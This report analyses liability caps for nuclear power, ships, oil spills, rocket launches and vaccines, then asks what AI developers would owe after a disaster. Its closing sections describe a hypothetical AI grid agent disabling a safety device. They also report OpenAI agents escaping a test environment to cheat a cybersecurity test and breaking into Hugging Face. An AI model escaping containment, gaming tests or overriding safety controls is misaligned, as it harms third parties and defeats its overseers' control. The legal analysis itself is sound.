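That accident began on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance was already available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced money for living expenses and asked people to return what they didn't use, and people returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

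The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers spent about $71 million in total, which Hanson's draft divides into $42 million for claims and $29 million for expenses. This was about half of the available cover ($140 million according to the NRC's backgrounder, $160 million according to the draft), and other operators paid nothing.

No accident has yet cost more than the first layer of insurance could pay. From 1957 to 2018, the insurers spent about $522 million on 243 alleged incidents, including Three Mile Island. The Act has therefore worked well for paying modest claims quickly, but nobody has collected a deferred premium or tested Congress's promise to pay more.

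### The Supreme Court upholds the cap

In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the year before Three Mile Island, the Supreme Court decided whether Congress could limit victims' claims in this way. It is still the leading case on the statute, according to OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*. An environmental group, a labour union and people living near two planned nuclear plants in the Carolinas had sued the utility and the regulator. They won in the lower court, which held that the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the possible damage, encouraged carelessness, and gave victims nothing adequate in return for the rights they lost. The court also thought the limit unfairly placed the cost of a national benefit on people living near a reactor.

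The Supreme Court reversed the decision. Chief Justice Burger treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which Congress may adopt if it has a rational reason, and he accepted encouraging private investment in nuclear power as one. He wrote that any figure would have been somewhat arbitrary, but that an accident with damages above the cap was unlikely and Congress had already promised to act if one happened.

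The Court also thought victims had received a fair substitute for their ordinary right to sue. They had an assured fund and did not have to prove fault, whereas a lawsuit against a bankrupt utility might have recovered very little. Because it found the substitute adequate, the Court did not have to decide whether the Constitution requires one. The case is therefore a stronger precedent for a cap that comes with guaranteed compensation than for a cap alone.

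The Court rejected the argument about carelessness because the cap did not relax the licensing rules and a utility would suffer huge losses of its own in an accident. It also accepted the lower court's finding that the plants would probably not have been built without the Act. The residents needed this finding to show that the Act affected them. The finding supported what the industry had told Congress, but it concerned particular plants in the 1970s, not every reactor since.

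### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for the insurance they would need to cover damage above it. The subsidy's yearly value is roughly the chance in a given year of an accident that exceeds the cap, multiplied by the average damage above the cap in such an accident. Economists' estimates vary widely because nobody knows either number well.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990) used the premiums that insurers charged for the cover they sold to infer the likelihood of larger losses. They valued the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the deferred premiums in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and reduced the second figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000. For a reactor that generates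 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the post-1988 estimates range from less than a hundredth of a cent to about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

A rough calculation shows how much these figures depend on the assumed odds and severity of an accident. Hanson's draft puts the chance of core damage at 5% over ten years. If this applies to the whole American fleet, as it appears to, the chance is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor per year. If every such accident did $50 billion of damage, the $33.7 billion above the ceiling would amount to a subsidy of about $1.8 million per reactor per year. If only one in ten released enough radiation to do that much damage, the subsidy would be about $180,000. If every accident did $200 billion of damage, it would be almost $10 million.

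Estimates based on premiums tend to be higher. At odds of 1 in 19,000, the average yearly cost of paying out a full $500 million policy is about $26,000, yet a site with one reactor pays a premium of $1.1 million. Some of the difference covers smaller claims and expenses, and some probably reflects insurers' caution about a risk they can't measure. Treating the whole premium as the expected cost of disasters therefore makes them seem much more likely than engineers think.

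These calculations don't quite measure what the cap is worth to operators, because some could not have paid for damage above the cap anyway. The cap may be worth very little to an operator with few assets.

### Fukushima under an uncapped law

Japan never capped its operators' liability. Under a 1961 law, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for all the damage it causes, and victims can't sue its suppliers. In March 2011 an earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that put the damage to the public above $90 billion. Hanson's draft gives more than $200 billion, a figure that appears to include the clean-up.

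Japanese law required TEPCO to carry only 120 billion yen of cover, about $1.5 billion at the time. It also excused operators from liability for damage caused by exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government refused to apply the exception. TEPCO therefore owed far more than it could pay.

The Japanese government decided not to let TEPCO go bankrupt. Parliament created a public body that borrowed with the state's backing and gave TEPCO the money to pay victims. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear operators have to repay it over decades through yearly contributions. In 2012 the government also put a trillion yen into TEPCO and took majority control. The old shareholders lost most of the value of their stock, though a bankruptcy might have wiped them out, and the company's lenders lost nothing.

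Electricity customers pay much of the bill, because operators can recover their contributions through their prices. Taxpayers cover the interest on the state's borrowing and part of the clean-up. Other operators are helping to pay for an accident they did not cause, much as they would under Price-Anderson, but Japan set up this arrangement only after the accident.

Even so, the uncapped law probably helped victims, because they had a legal claim to full compensation and the state had to find a way to pay it. After a similar American accident, operators would owe at most $47.8 billion, and victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

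### Did the cap make operators careless?

In Shavell's model, a company takes less care when it can lose less. The owner of a single reactor would pay at most $166 million towards the $50 billion accident, or about 0.3% of the damage. It would owe the same amount if the accident happened at another company's reactor, so the duty to pay victims gives it hardly any more reason to prevent an accident at its own plant than at another company's.

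An accident also causes the operator losses of its own. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took about 12 years and cost $973 million, almost fourteen times what insurers spent on the public's claims and related expenses, and the owner also lost the reactor. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged site, but an owner still loses the income from a ruined plant.

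These losses give an operator a strong reason to prevent meltdowns, but much less reason to take precautions that only protect the neighbours. A wrecked reactor costs its owner roughly the same whether the radiation stays inside the building or spreads across a city, so an operator thinking only of its own money would spend too little on containing a release. The cap matters most for these precautions, and so does the regulator, which can require them whatever the operator stands to lose.

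Trout argues that insurers and other operators make up for much of the weakness in liability. American Nuclear Insurers sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations. Utilities also insure one another through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO also inspects plants. When one utility ignored warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

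Pooled payments give operators a reason to support this kind of inspection, since nearly any accident they might help pay for would happen at another company's plant. But the payments are unlikely to explain why the inspections began. The industry founded INPO in 1979, just after Three Mile Island, when an operator risked only $5 million per reactor in deferred premiums. Operators probably had more to fear from the public and the regulator, either of which could have shut down safe plants because of a dangerous one. Trout himself lists public trust and the threat of regulation among the reasons the system worked. He also argues for a similar system for AI, and the studies he cites describe how insurers and INPO operate without comparing similar plants with and without them.

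Congress supplemented liability with penalties for contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. The department pays all the damages when a contractor causes an accident, so these contractors have even less to lose than commercial operators. The law lets the department fine them for breaking safety rules, and their directors and employees can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations.

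Researchers probably cannot separate the effects of the cap from those of the insurers, INPO and the NRC, because large commercial reactors have all been under the same liability rules, and each change in those rules has applied to all of them at once. After *Bestfoods*, by contrast, researchers could compare parent companies that gained protection with others that already had it.

The nearest thing to a natural experiment came when regulated utilities sold or transferred reactors to companies competing in electricity markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found no sign that safety got worse at these reactors, and some measures improved. A likely reason is that a competing company earns nothing while its reactor is shut down. This suggests that operators respond to their own losses, but the cap covered every reactor in the study, so the result doesn't show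 what operators would have done without it.

The good record since 1979 also can't show whether the cap has made accidents more likely. If the chance of core damage somewhere in the fleet is 5% per decade, the chance of four decades without any is about 81%. If the cap had doubled that risk to 10%, the chance of the same record would still be about 66%.

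## How do the limits for ships, oil spills, rockets and vaccines work?

The Price-Anderson Act caps what nuclear operators owe but also guarantees victims a large fund. America's oldest liability cap, which protects shipowners, guarantees victims little more than the value of what is left of the ship. Congress has since written separate rules for oil spills, rocket launches and vaccines, which differ widely in what they give victims in return for the limit.

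### Ships

Congress passed the Limitation of Liability Act in 1851 to help American shipowners compete with British ones, whose law already protected them. Under the U.S. Code's *General limit of liability*, an owner's total liability cannot exceed the value of the ship plus its "pending freight", the money it earns from that voyage. The limit covers lost cargo, collisions and injuries, but not the crew's wages. If several people own the ship, each owes only a share proportional to their stake.

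The limit depends on the ship's value after the accident, as the UK P&I Club's *US Limitation of Liability Act (46 USC section 183)* explains. In January 1889 the steamship *Main* collided with the *Montana* on the Patapsco river in Maryland. In the resulting U.S. Supreme Court case, *The Main v. Williams*, the parties had agreed that the *Main* was worth $70,000, and appraisers valued its freight at $1,577.38, so its owner would owe at most about $71,600, however much damage the ship had done. If the *Main* had sunk, the limit would have been close to zero, which means the limit can be lowest in the worst accidents. The owner could also have kept any insurance money for the lost ship, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1886 that victims had no claim to it.

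After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, its British owner asked a federal court in New York to limit its liability to the value of the recovered lifeboats and the voyage's earnings, which together came to less than $100,000. The claims exceeded $16 million. British law, which based its limit on a ship's tonnage, would have allowed victims roughly $3 million. In 1914 the Supreme Court held that a foreign owner could use the American limit. The claimants settled two years later for about $664,000, several times that limit but only about 4% of what they had asked for.

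Congress added a minimum for deaths and injuries in the 1930s, after a fire on the liner *Morro Castle* killed more than 130 people. If the ship's value leaves too little for these victims, the owner of a seagoing vessel must provide up to $420 per ton for them, a figure Congress last raised in 1984. For a ship the size of the *Titanic*, this would be about $19 million, or $13,000 for each of the roughly 1,500 people who died. The minimum doesn't apply to tugs, barges, tankers, fishing boats or pleasure yachts.

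#### When the owner knew

An owner loses the limit if the accident happened with his or her "privity or knowledge". The owner usually keeps it if a competent captain makes a sudden mistake far out at sea, but usually loses it if he or she sent the ship out with a broken radar or an untrained crew. Courts also ask what the owner would have learned from a reasonable inspection, so an owner who avoids finding out about a problem can still lose the limit. When the owner is a company, its senior managers' knowledge counts. In claims for death or injury on the seagoing ships covered by the minimum, anything the captain knew before the voyage began also counts.

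The owner bears the burden of proof. Transocean, which owned the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig, could not meet it. The rig exploded and sank in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. Within weeks Transocean asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million, although it had insured the rig for $560 million. In 2014 a federal judge found the company negligent and refused to let it use the limit.

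Asking a court to limit liability can help a shipowner even if the court may refuse. According to the UK P&I Club, the owner can obtain an injunction that forces everyone with a claim to bring it in the same case. This stops the first people to sue from taking all the money, but it also lets the owner move the dispute to a federal court without a jury. When a fire on the dive boat *Conception* killed 34 people off California in 2019, the owner asked for the limit within days. Congress responded in 2022 by removing the protection from small passenger vessels.

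The Act does not seem to have saved the industry that Congress wanted to help. American ships carried about two-thirds of the country's foreign trade in 1860 and less than a tenth by 1910. The Civil War and the change from wooden to iron ships probably caused most of the decline, which might have been even worse without the Act.

### Oil spills

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska and replaced the 1851 limit for oil pollution. It makes the owner or operator of a leaking ship or facility strictly liable for cleaning up the oil and compensating people it harms, with narrow exceptions such as an act of war. In return, the Act caps what the owner or operator owes for each spill.

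The cap for tankers depends on size and design. In 2006 Congress set it at $3,000 per ton for large tankers with a single hull and $1,900 per ton for those with a double hull, which are less likely to leak after a collision. At those rates, the owner of a 100,000-ton tanker would owe up to $300 million with a single hull and up to $190 million with a double hull. Very small ships have minimum amounts, and regulators have since raised the figures for inflation. The lower cap for double hulls rewards owners for taking a precaution that inspectors can easily check.

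After a spill from an offshore oil well, the company pays the full cost of the clean-up, but its liability for other damage, such as fishermen's lost income, is capped. The cap was originally $75 million. The law told the President to adjust its caps for inflation every three years, but this one was still $75 million at the time of the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, by which point inflation had reduced its value by about 40%. Regulators didn't raise it until December 2014, when it became about $134 million.

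Owners of larger ships and of offshore facilities must also prove in advance that they can pay a set amount, usually by buying insurance. This protects victims, up to that amount, if the company itself can't pay the damages it owes.

#### How a company loses the cap

A company loses its cap if gross negligence (extreme carelessness), wilful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety rule caused the spill. Even an ordinary violation counts, including one by a contractor. The company also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with the clean-up.

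These conditions can make a capped company more careful than an uncapped one. In the earlier example, a company with $200 billion in assets has a project that could cause a $500 billion accident. It would spend $1.4 billion on safety with no cap, and nothing with an unconditional cap of $10 billion. Suppose instead that it keeps the $10 billion cap only if it obeys safety rules that cost $2.3 billion to follow. Obeying them would cost about $2.32 billion on average, including the small chance of having to pay the $10 billion. Ignoring them would put all its assets at risk again, and even its cheapest option would then cost about $2.39 billion on average. The company would therefore obey the rules and spend $2.3 billion on safety, which is the best level for society.

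This works only if regulators know the right level of care and courts detect violations. It also fails for the company with only $50 billion, which can ignore the rules at an average cost of $1 billion. Even when it works, if an accident still happens, its victims can collect only $10 billion from the company.

#### The trust fund

Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund to pay for damage above the cap. The fund compensates victims and can also reimburse a company that has paid more than its limit (Federal Register, 2014). Its money has come mainly from a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil, so the industry and its customers share the cost of the largest spills. The fund's payments are also capped, originally at $1 billion per spill.

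The damage from the *Deepwater Horizon* spill far exceeded what the cap and the fund would have covered. BP, which operated the well, waived the $75 million cap and agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims and other costs, more than 250 times as much. In 2014 the judge who ruled against Transocean also found BP grossly negligent, so BP would have lost the cap anyway. BP later put its total costs, including clean-up and penalties, at about $65 billion. Victims were fortunate that BP was so rich. If a driller worth $500 million had caused the same spill, losing the cap would have made little difference, because limited liability would still have protected its shareholders.

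Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act also required double hulls and better emergency plans, and it raised the liability limits, so the decline is not evidence that a cap improves safety. States can impose liability above the federal cap, and several, including Alaska and California, have set no limit at all. Oil companies have kept sending tankers to both states, which is some evidence that the industry doesn't need a cap.

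### Rockets

A rocket launch company can owe strangers an unlimited amount, though people sometimes describe the rules as a cap or a waiver. Congress offered to have the government pay part of the bill instead. It did so in 1988 to encourage a young industry, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) gives a second reason. Two space treaties make the United States liable to other countries for damage done by launches it is responsible for, so taxpayers already bore some of the risk.

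The company must first buy insurance for the "maximum probable loss", the largest loss that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reasonably expects from the launch. The FAA bases this estimate on the rocket, the launch site, the flight path and the people who might be beneath it. The U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* caps the required insurance for third-party claims at $500 million, or at the most that insurers will sell at a reasonable price if that is less. *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the FAA required an average of about $99 million, with amounts ranging from $23 million to $267 million.

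If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay the next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress has to approve the money, and the government won't pay for harm caused by the company's wilful misconduct. The company is again responsible for any claims above that amount.

Suppose a rocket crashes into a city and does $6 billion of damage. The company's insurer pays the first $0.1 billion, the government pays about $4 billion, and the company owes the remaining $1.9 billion. If Congress refuses to approve the government's share, the company owes $5.9 billion. Victims are no worse off than under ordinary law, and they may be much better off, because few launch companies could pay for that much damage themselves.

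The participants in a rocket launch waive their claims against one another. The launch company, its customer and their contractors each agree to bear their own losses, so the owner of a destroyed satellite can't sue the maker of a faulty engine. People outside the launch, such as someone whose house the rocket hits, don't waive any claims. Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's newsletter, lists SpaceX's launches among technologies with a liability "waiver", which may refer to these agreements between participants.

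#### What the government's promise is worth

The FAA tries to set the insurance high enough to cover every loss with more than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. If it succeeds, the government's layer costs very little. In 2012 that layer was $2.7 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of paying all of it costs an average of $270 per launch. Insurers charged far more for the risks they covered, with premiums of about 1% of the amount insured, or roughly $1 million for an average policy, according to GAO. At that rate, raising the average policy to $500 million, about the most that insurers would sell, would have cost another $4 million per launch. Insurers often charge a lower rate for higher layers, though, because they are less likely to have to pay them.

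The two figures differ so much partly because insurers charge for uncertainty and expenses, and partly because the FAA's estimates may be wrong. GAO found that the FAA had used the same method since 1988 without updating important inputs, such as the cost of a casualty. GAO's follow-up report, *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), said that the FAA had still not fully completed the evaluation that Congress had ordered. If the FAA sets the required insurance too low, taxpayers take on risks that the company could have insured.

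The arrangement for rocket launches is untested. As of 2012, no claim anywhere in the world had exceeded a launch company's insurance, and no launch licensed by the FAA had caused casualties or substantial damage to outsiders. Launches usually take place over the ocean, and the FAA reviews each operator's safety before granting a licence. It can later suspend the licence or fine the company up to $100,000 a day for each violation. These rules probably affect safety more than the rules about who pays for a very unlikely disaster.

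There is also little evidence that the government's promise keeps American companies in business. Launch companies and their customers told GAO that ending the promise could raise prices and send business abroad, where China, France and Russia promised to pay without any limit. GAO concluded that the effect was unknown. American companies made no commercial launches in 2011 but conducted 154 in 2024, nearly 60% of all launches worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service. The two counts differ slightly in what they include. The same federal promise was in force in both years, so it can't explain the change. SpaceX's cheaper, reusable rockets are a more likely explanation.

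Congress has never made the promise permanent. At one stage Congress renewed it about a year at a time, according to Resources, and a defence bill most recently extended it from September 2025 to September 2028, according to SpaceNews. This lets Congress reconsider the arrangement regularly, but companies planning a rocket that will take ten years to develop can't rely on it.

### Vaccines

Vaccines provide the best evidence that liability can drive companies out of a useful business. In the early 1980s, parents increasingly sued the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP), claiming it had caused brain damage. Two of its three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, and when it had production problems in 1984, doctors ran short of doses. Scientists later cast serious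 doubt on many of the claims, but the companies still had to defend against them.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 moved most disputes over vaccine injuries out of the ordinary courts. Someone who believes a routine vaccine injured them must first file a petition with the Court of Federal Claims, under the U.S. Code's *Petitions for compensation*. The government, not the manufacturer, is the defendant, and the victim doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine, and if one of them appears within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes the vaccine caused it. For any other injury, the victim has to prove the connection.

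The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, but no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering, a limit that has not changed since 1986. It has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988.

The tax makes vaccine prices reflect some of the harm that vaccines do, much as an insurance premium would. But companies pay the same tax on a safer vaccine against the same disease, so the tax gives them no reason to make one.

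#### What victims can still sue for

A victim who rejects the court's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but the U.S. Code's *Standards of responsibility* rules out most of the useful claims. A company owes nothing for "unavoidable" side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. If it followed the federal drug rules, the law presumes that its warnings were proper. The victim can overcome this presumption by showing that the company deceived regulators or wrongfully withheld safety information, or with clear and convincing evidence that it was careless despite following the rules. States can't ban lawsuits that the federal law still allows.

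The word "unavoidable" left it unclear whether a victim could argue that the company should have designed a safer vaccine. The parents of Hannah Bruesewitz made this argument after the compensation court rejected their claim that the DTP vaccine had disabled her. FindLaw recounts that a trial court ruled that federal law barred the argument, and in 2011 the Supreme Court agreed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress had left vaccine design to regulators. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that this left nobody to make companies keep improving a vaccine after approval, because regulators don't require it.

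Experience so far gives both of them some support. In 1996 regulators approved a version of the DTP vaccine for infants with fewer side effects, and it soon replaced the old one even though manufacturers faced much less risk of lawsuits. In 1999 the maker of a rotavirus vaccine withdrew it within about a year of approval, after the national side-effect reporting system detected cases of blocked bowels. But other countries had used a gentler whooping cough vaccine for years before 1996, and the threat of lawsuits might have brought it to American infants sooner.

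The Act probably helped keep manufacturers in the market. Lawsuits over DTP fell sharply, and the remaining supplier stayed. But most routine childhood vaccines still ran short at some point in 2001 and 2002, partly because another company had stopped making tetanus vaccine for reasons that had little to do with injury claims.

#### Emergencies and the PREP Act

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 goes further. When the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares a public health emergency or a credible risk of one, the Secretary can grant immunity to those who make, distribute or administer vaccines, drugs, tests and other products to deal with it. With that immunity, a manufacturer is not liable even for gross carelessness. Victims can sue only over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they have to prove it by clear and convincing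 evidence.

Victims can apply to a separate compensation fund, but it is much less generous than the one for routine vaccines. It covers only serious injuries and deaths, pays nothing for pain and suffering, and requires people to apply within a year of receiving the product. No court reviews its decisions. Taxpayers provide the money, so the products' prices don't reflect the injuries they cause. People filed more than 13,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and other products, and by 2025 the fund had paid only a few dozen of them. Many of the rest may have involved injuries that the product didn't cause, but the low number suggests the fund is a poor substitute for the right to sue.

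The case for public money is stronger for vaccines than for most products, because vaccination also protects unvaccinated people. Tran doubts that the same reasoning applies to technologies that don't clearly provide this kind of public benefit.

### The limits compared

The table compares these arrangements with the one for nuclear power.

| Activity | Who is protected | Fault standard | Size of the limit | What forfeits it | Who pays above it | Fund for victims | Safety regulator |
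|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships (1851) | Shipowner | Usually negligence or an unsafe ship | Ship's value after the accident plus freight, with a minimum for some deaths and injuries | Owner's privity or knowledge | Nobody | No, only what the owner pays in | Yes, today |
| Oil spills (1990) | Owner or operator | Strict liability | Depends on ship size; for offshore wells, originally $75 million plus the whole clean-up | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, safety violation, or failure to report or cooperate | Fund, up to its own limit | Yes, mainly from a tax on oil | Yes |
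| Rockets (1988) | Launch company, contractors and customers | Ordinary tort law | No cap; insurance of up to $500 million, then about $4 billion from the government | Wilful misconduct ends the government's help | Launch company | No, Congress must approve the money | Yes, with a licence |
| Routine vaccines (1986) | Manufacturers and those who give the vaccine | None for the fund; a defect or carelessness for most lawsuits | No liability for unavoidable side effects | Poor manufacturing or warnings | Fund | Yes, from a tax on vaccines | Yes, with approval |
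| Emergency products (2005) | Makers, distributors and those who give them | None for the fund; wilful misconduct for lawsuits | Immunity | Wilful misconduct | Fund, for serious injuries only | Yes, from taxpayers | Yes, with approval or emergency permission |
| Nuclear power (1957) | Operator and suppliers | In effect strict liability after a declared serious accident | About $16.3 billion for one large reactor | Nothing | Congress, if it chooses | Yes, from insurance and other operators | Yes, with a licence |

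The 1851 Act comes closest to a plain subsidy. It doesn't require owners to carry insurance, and victims must prove fault under ordinary law and bear any losses above the limit. This subsidy doesn't appear in a government budget because the victims pay for it.

The PREP Act is also largely a subsidy, paid for partly by taxpayers and partly by injured people whose claims the fund rejects. The strongest argument for it is that an emergency may leave no time to arrange anything better. Launch companies also receive a subsidy, since they pay nothing for the government's promise to them, but taxpayers bear the cost and victims can only gain from it. The companies must also carry insurance and hold a licence.

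Oil companies and nuclear operators got their caps in exchange for heavier obligations. They must show they can pay a minimum amount, they face strict liability or something close to it, and each industry helps pay for accidents that exceed one company's share. The 1986 Act doesn't require vaccine manufacturers to carry insurance, but the tax on their products pays for a fund that compensates people without proof of fault, and regulators must approve each vaccine before it goes on sale.

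Most of these laws remove the protection if a company behaves badly enough, but their tests differ widely. A shipowner has to prove it was not at fault to keep its limit, and an oil company can lose its cap because a contractor broke a safety rule. Someone suing under the PREP Act has to prove deliberate wrongdoing by the company. The nuclear cap applies no matter how reckless the operator was.

In real disasters, the caps for ships and oil spills have held less firmly than their wording suggests. The *Titanic*'s owner settled for several times its limit, Transocean lost its limit in court, and BP gave up its cap under political pressure before a judge found that it had no right to one. An investor would be unwise to treat such a cap as the most a company could lose in a catastrophe, because courts and politicians try hardest to set caps aside after the worst accidents.

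## What would an AI developer and its investors have to pay after a disaster today?

Frontier AI developers have no liability cap like those for ships and nuclear reactors, so what they owe after a disaster depends mainly on ordinary tort law. To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it by taking too few precautions, and thereby caused their loss. How hard this is depends on whether the harm began with a malicious user, a customer's system or the developer's own experiment.

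### A user misuses a model

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that attacks a city's power grid, burning out equipment and starting fires. The victims' best argument is that the developer carelessly released the model without testing what it could do or adding effective safeguards.

A developer's duty covers anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, but if a criminal misuses its model, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to accept this defence only if the developer could not have foreseen the misuse. A developer would find it difficult to argue that it could not have foreseen cyberattacks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool in 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets. Even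 so, states could disagree over AI misuse, as they have over suits against gun makers.

Victims would also have difficulty proving that the developer breached its duty of care, because a jury would ask what a reasonable developer does to prevent misuse, and the industry hasn't settled on an answer. Their case is stronger if competitors used a safeguard that the developer left out.

The victims may never learn that the criminal used an AI model. If they do, they must show that the safeguards would have made a difference. The developer might argue that the criminal could have downloaded a free model instead. The developer's records of the conversation may show what the model contributed, but not what the criminal would have done without it.

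The developer may also owe only part of the damages. Suppose the attack does $10 billion of damage, and a jury assigns 70% of the blame to the criminal and 30% to the developer. If the criminal couldn't pay, the developer would owe the full $10 billion in some states. In others it would owe only $3 billion, and the victims would not recover the rest.

Courts also usually reject negligence claims for lost income from people who suffered no injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court turned down such claims from businesses near a huge gas leak in Los Angeles. A restaurant could sue over the power grid attack if its kitchen burned, but probably not if it only closed for a week. The developer might therefore never owe anything for much of the economic harm from a cyberattack.

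Product liability could help the victims, because strangers as well as buyers can usually sue over a defective product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. That may be changing, since in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. But victims who sue over a product's design often have to show that a safer design was practical, which is similar to proving negligence.

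The victims could also argue that releasing a powerful model is an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make the developer strictly liable. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care could remove it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. They usually don't apply this rule to a dangerous object after it has left its maker's control. That would help a developer that published its model for anyone to download more than one that kept the model on its own servers. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts think AI is useful to society.

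Some smaller misuse cases have already reached the courts. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) describes lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI in October. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. They want damages, civil penalties and some of OpenAI's profits, but had not proved their allegations when the article was published. Plaintiffs in dozens of private lawsuits claim that ChatGPT contributed to suicides, mental health crises or violence, and those in a few suits say it helped users plan mass shootings.

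### A company's AI system fails

Suppose a power company lets an AI agent control its grid. The agent turns off a safety device to save money, and the resulting fire destroys a neighbourhood.

The residents would probably sue the power company first. It chose the agent, decided what the agent could control, and could have had an employee approve each important command. If reasonable supervision would have prevented the fire, the power company is negligent, even if nobody there expected the agent to behave this way.

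The residents may not need to explain what went wrong inside the model. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court could infer fault when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, without examining its data. A court might also infer fault when an agent turns off a safety device for no good reason. That inference would help the residents' case against the power company, but they would need more evidence that the developer was also at fault.

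The developer's liability would depend heavily on what it had told customers. If it advertised the agent for running power grids, it should have tested how the agent handles safety equipment. If it told customers never to give the agent that kind of control, a jury might blame the power company for most of the damage. But if the developer could have foreseen the power company's carelessness, that carelessness would not normally excuse it completely. A cloud provider or a firm that customised the model might also share the blame.

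Product liability fits this case better than it fits the first, especially if the developer sold the model as part of a physical control system. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits worse, because running a power grid is a common and useful activity.

Contracts could shift the cost of a disaster from one company to another. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no maximum. Depending on their terms, such indemnities could make a developer pay for a disaster even if the victims sued only its customer.

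### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An independent evaluation cited in Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* found that the agents were looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

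If Hugging Face sued for negligence, its claim would be simpler than the victims' claims in the first two cases, because there was no criminal or customer to share the blame and the agents' messages would help show what caused the intrusion. The main dispute would be whether OpenAI took reasonable care. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had disabled the agents' cyber safeguards and given them tasks they could not solve as intended. Another complaint alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the intrusion.

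A California law signed in 2025 also prevents a company from avoiding liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable care or that it could not have foreseen what the agents would do.

After the next AI escape, developers will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

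This case is also the best candidate for strict liability, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and few companies do anything similar. The closest comparison in existing law may be an owner's liability for a wild animal that escapes. But if simple precautions such as disconnecting the test from the internet would have removed the danger, a court might decide that negligence law is enough. Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI was using the agents in its own test, not supplying them to a customer.

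#### The lawsuits that followed

Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead.

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California. LASST wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the intrusion serious but said the lawsuit had no merit.

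LASST faces two obstacles. The first is that the agents did not attack LASST itself, and the state's unfair competition law requires it to show that it lost money or property. LASST argues that having to divert staff time and resources to respond to the incident counts as such a loss. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

The second obstacle is proving knowledge. LASST accuses OpenAI of violating a California law against knowingly accessing computers without permission. LASST claims that the agents knew what they were doing, and that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew too or deliberately avoided finding out. A judge might decide that only the humans' knowledge counts. Hugging Face would not have had this problem with a negligence claim, because carelessness would have been enough.

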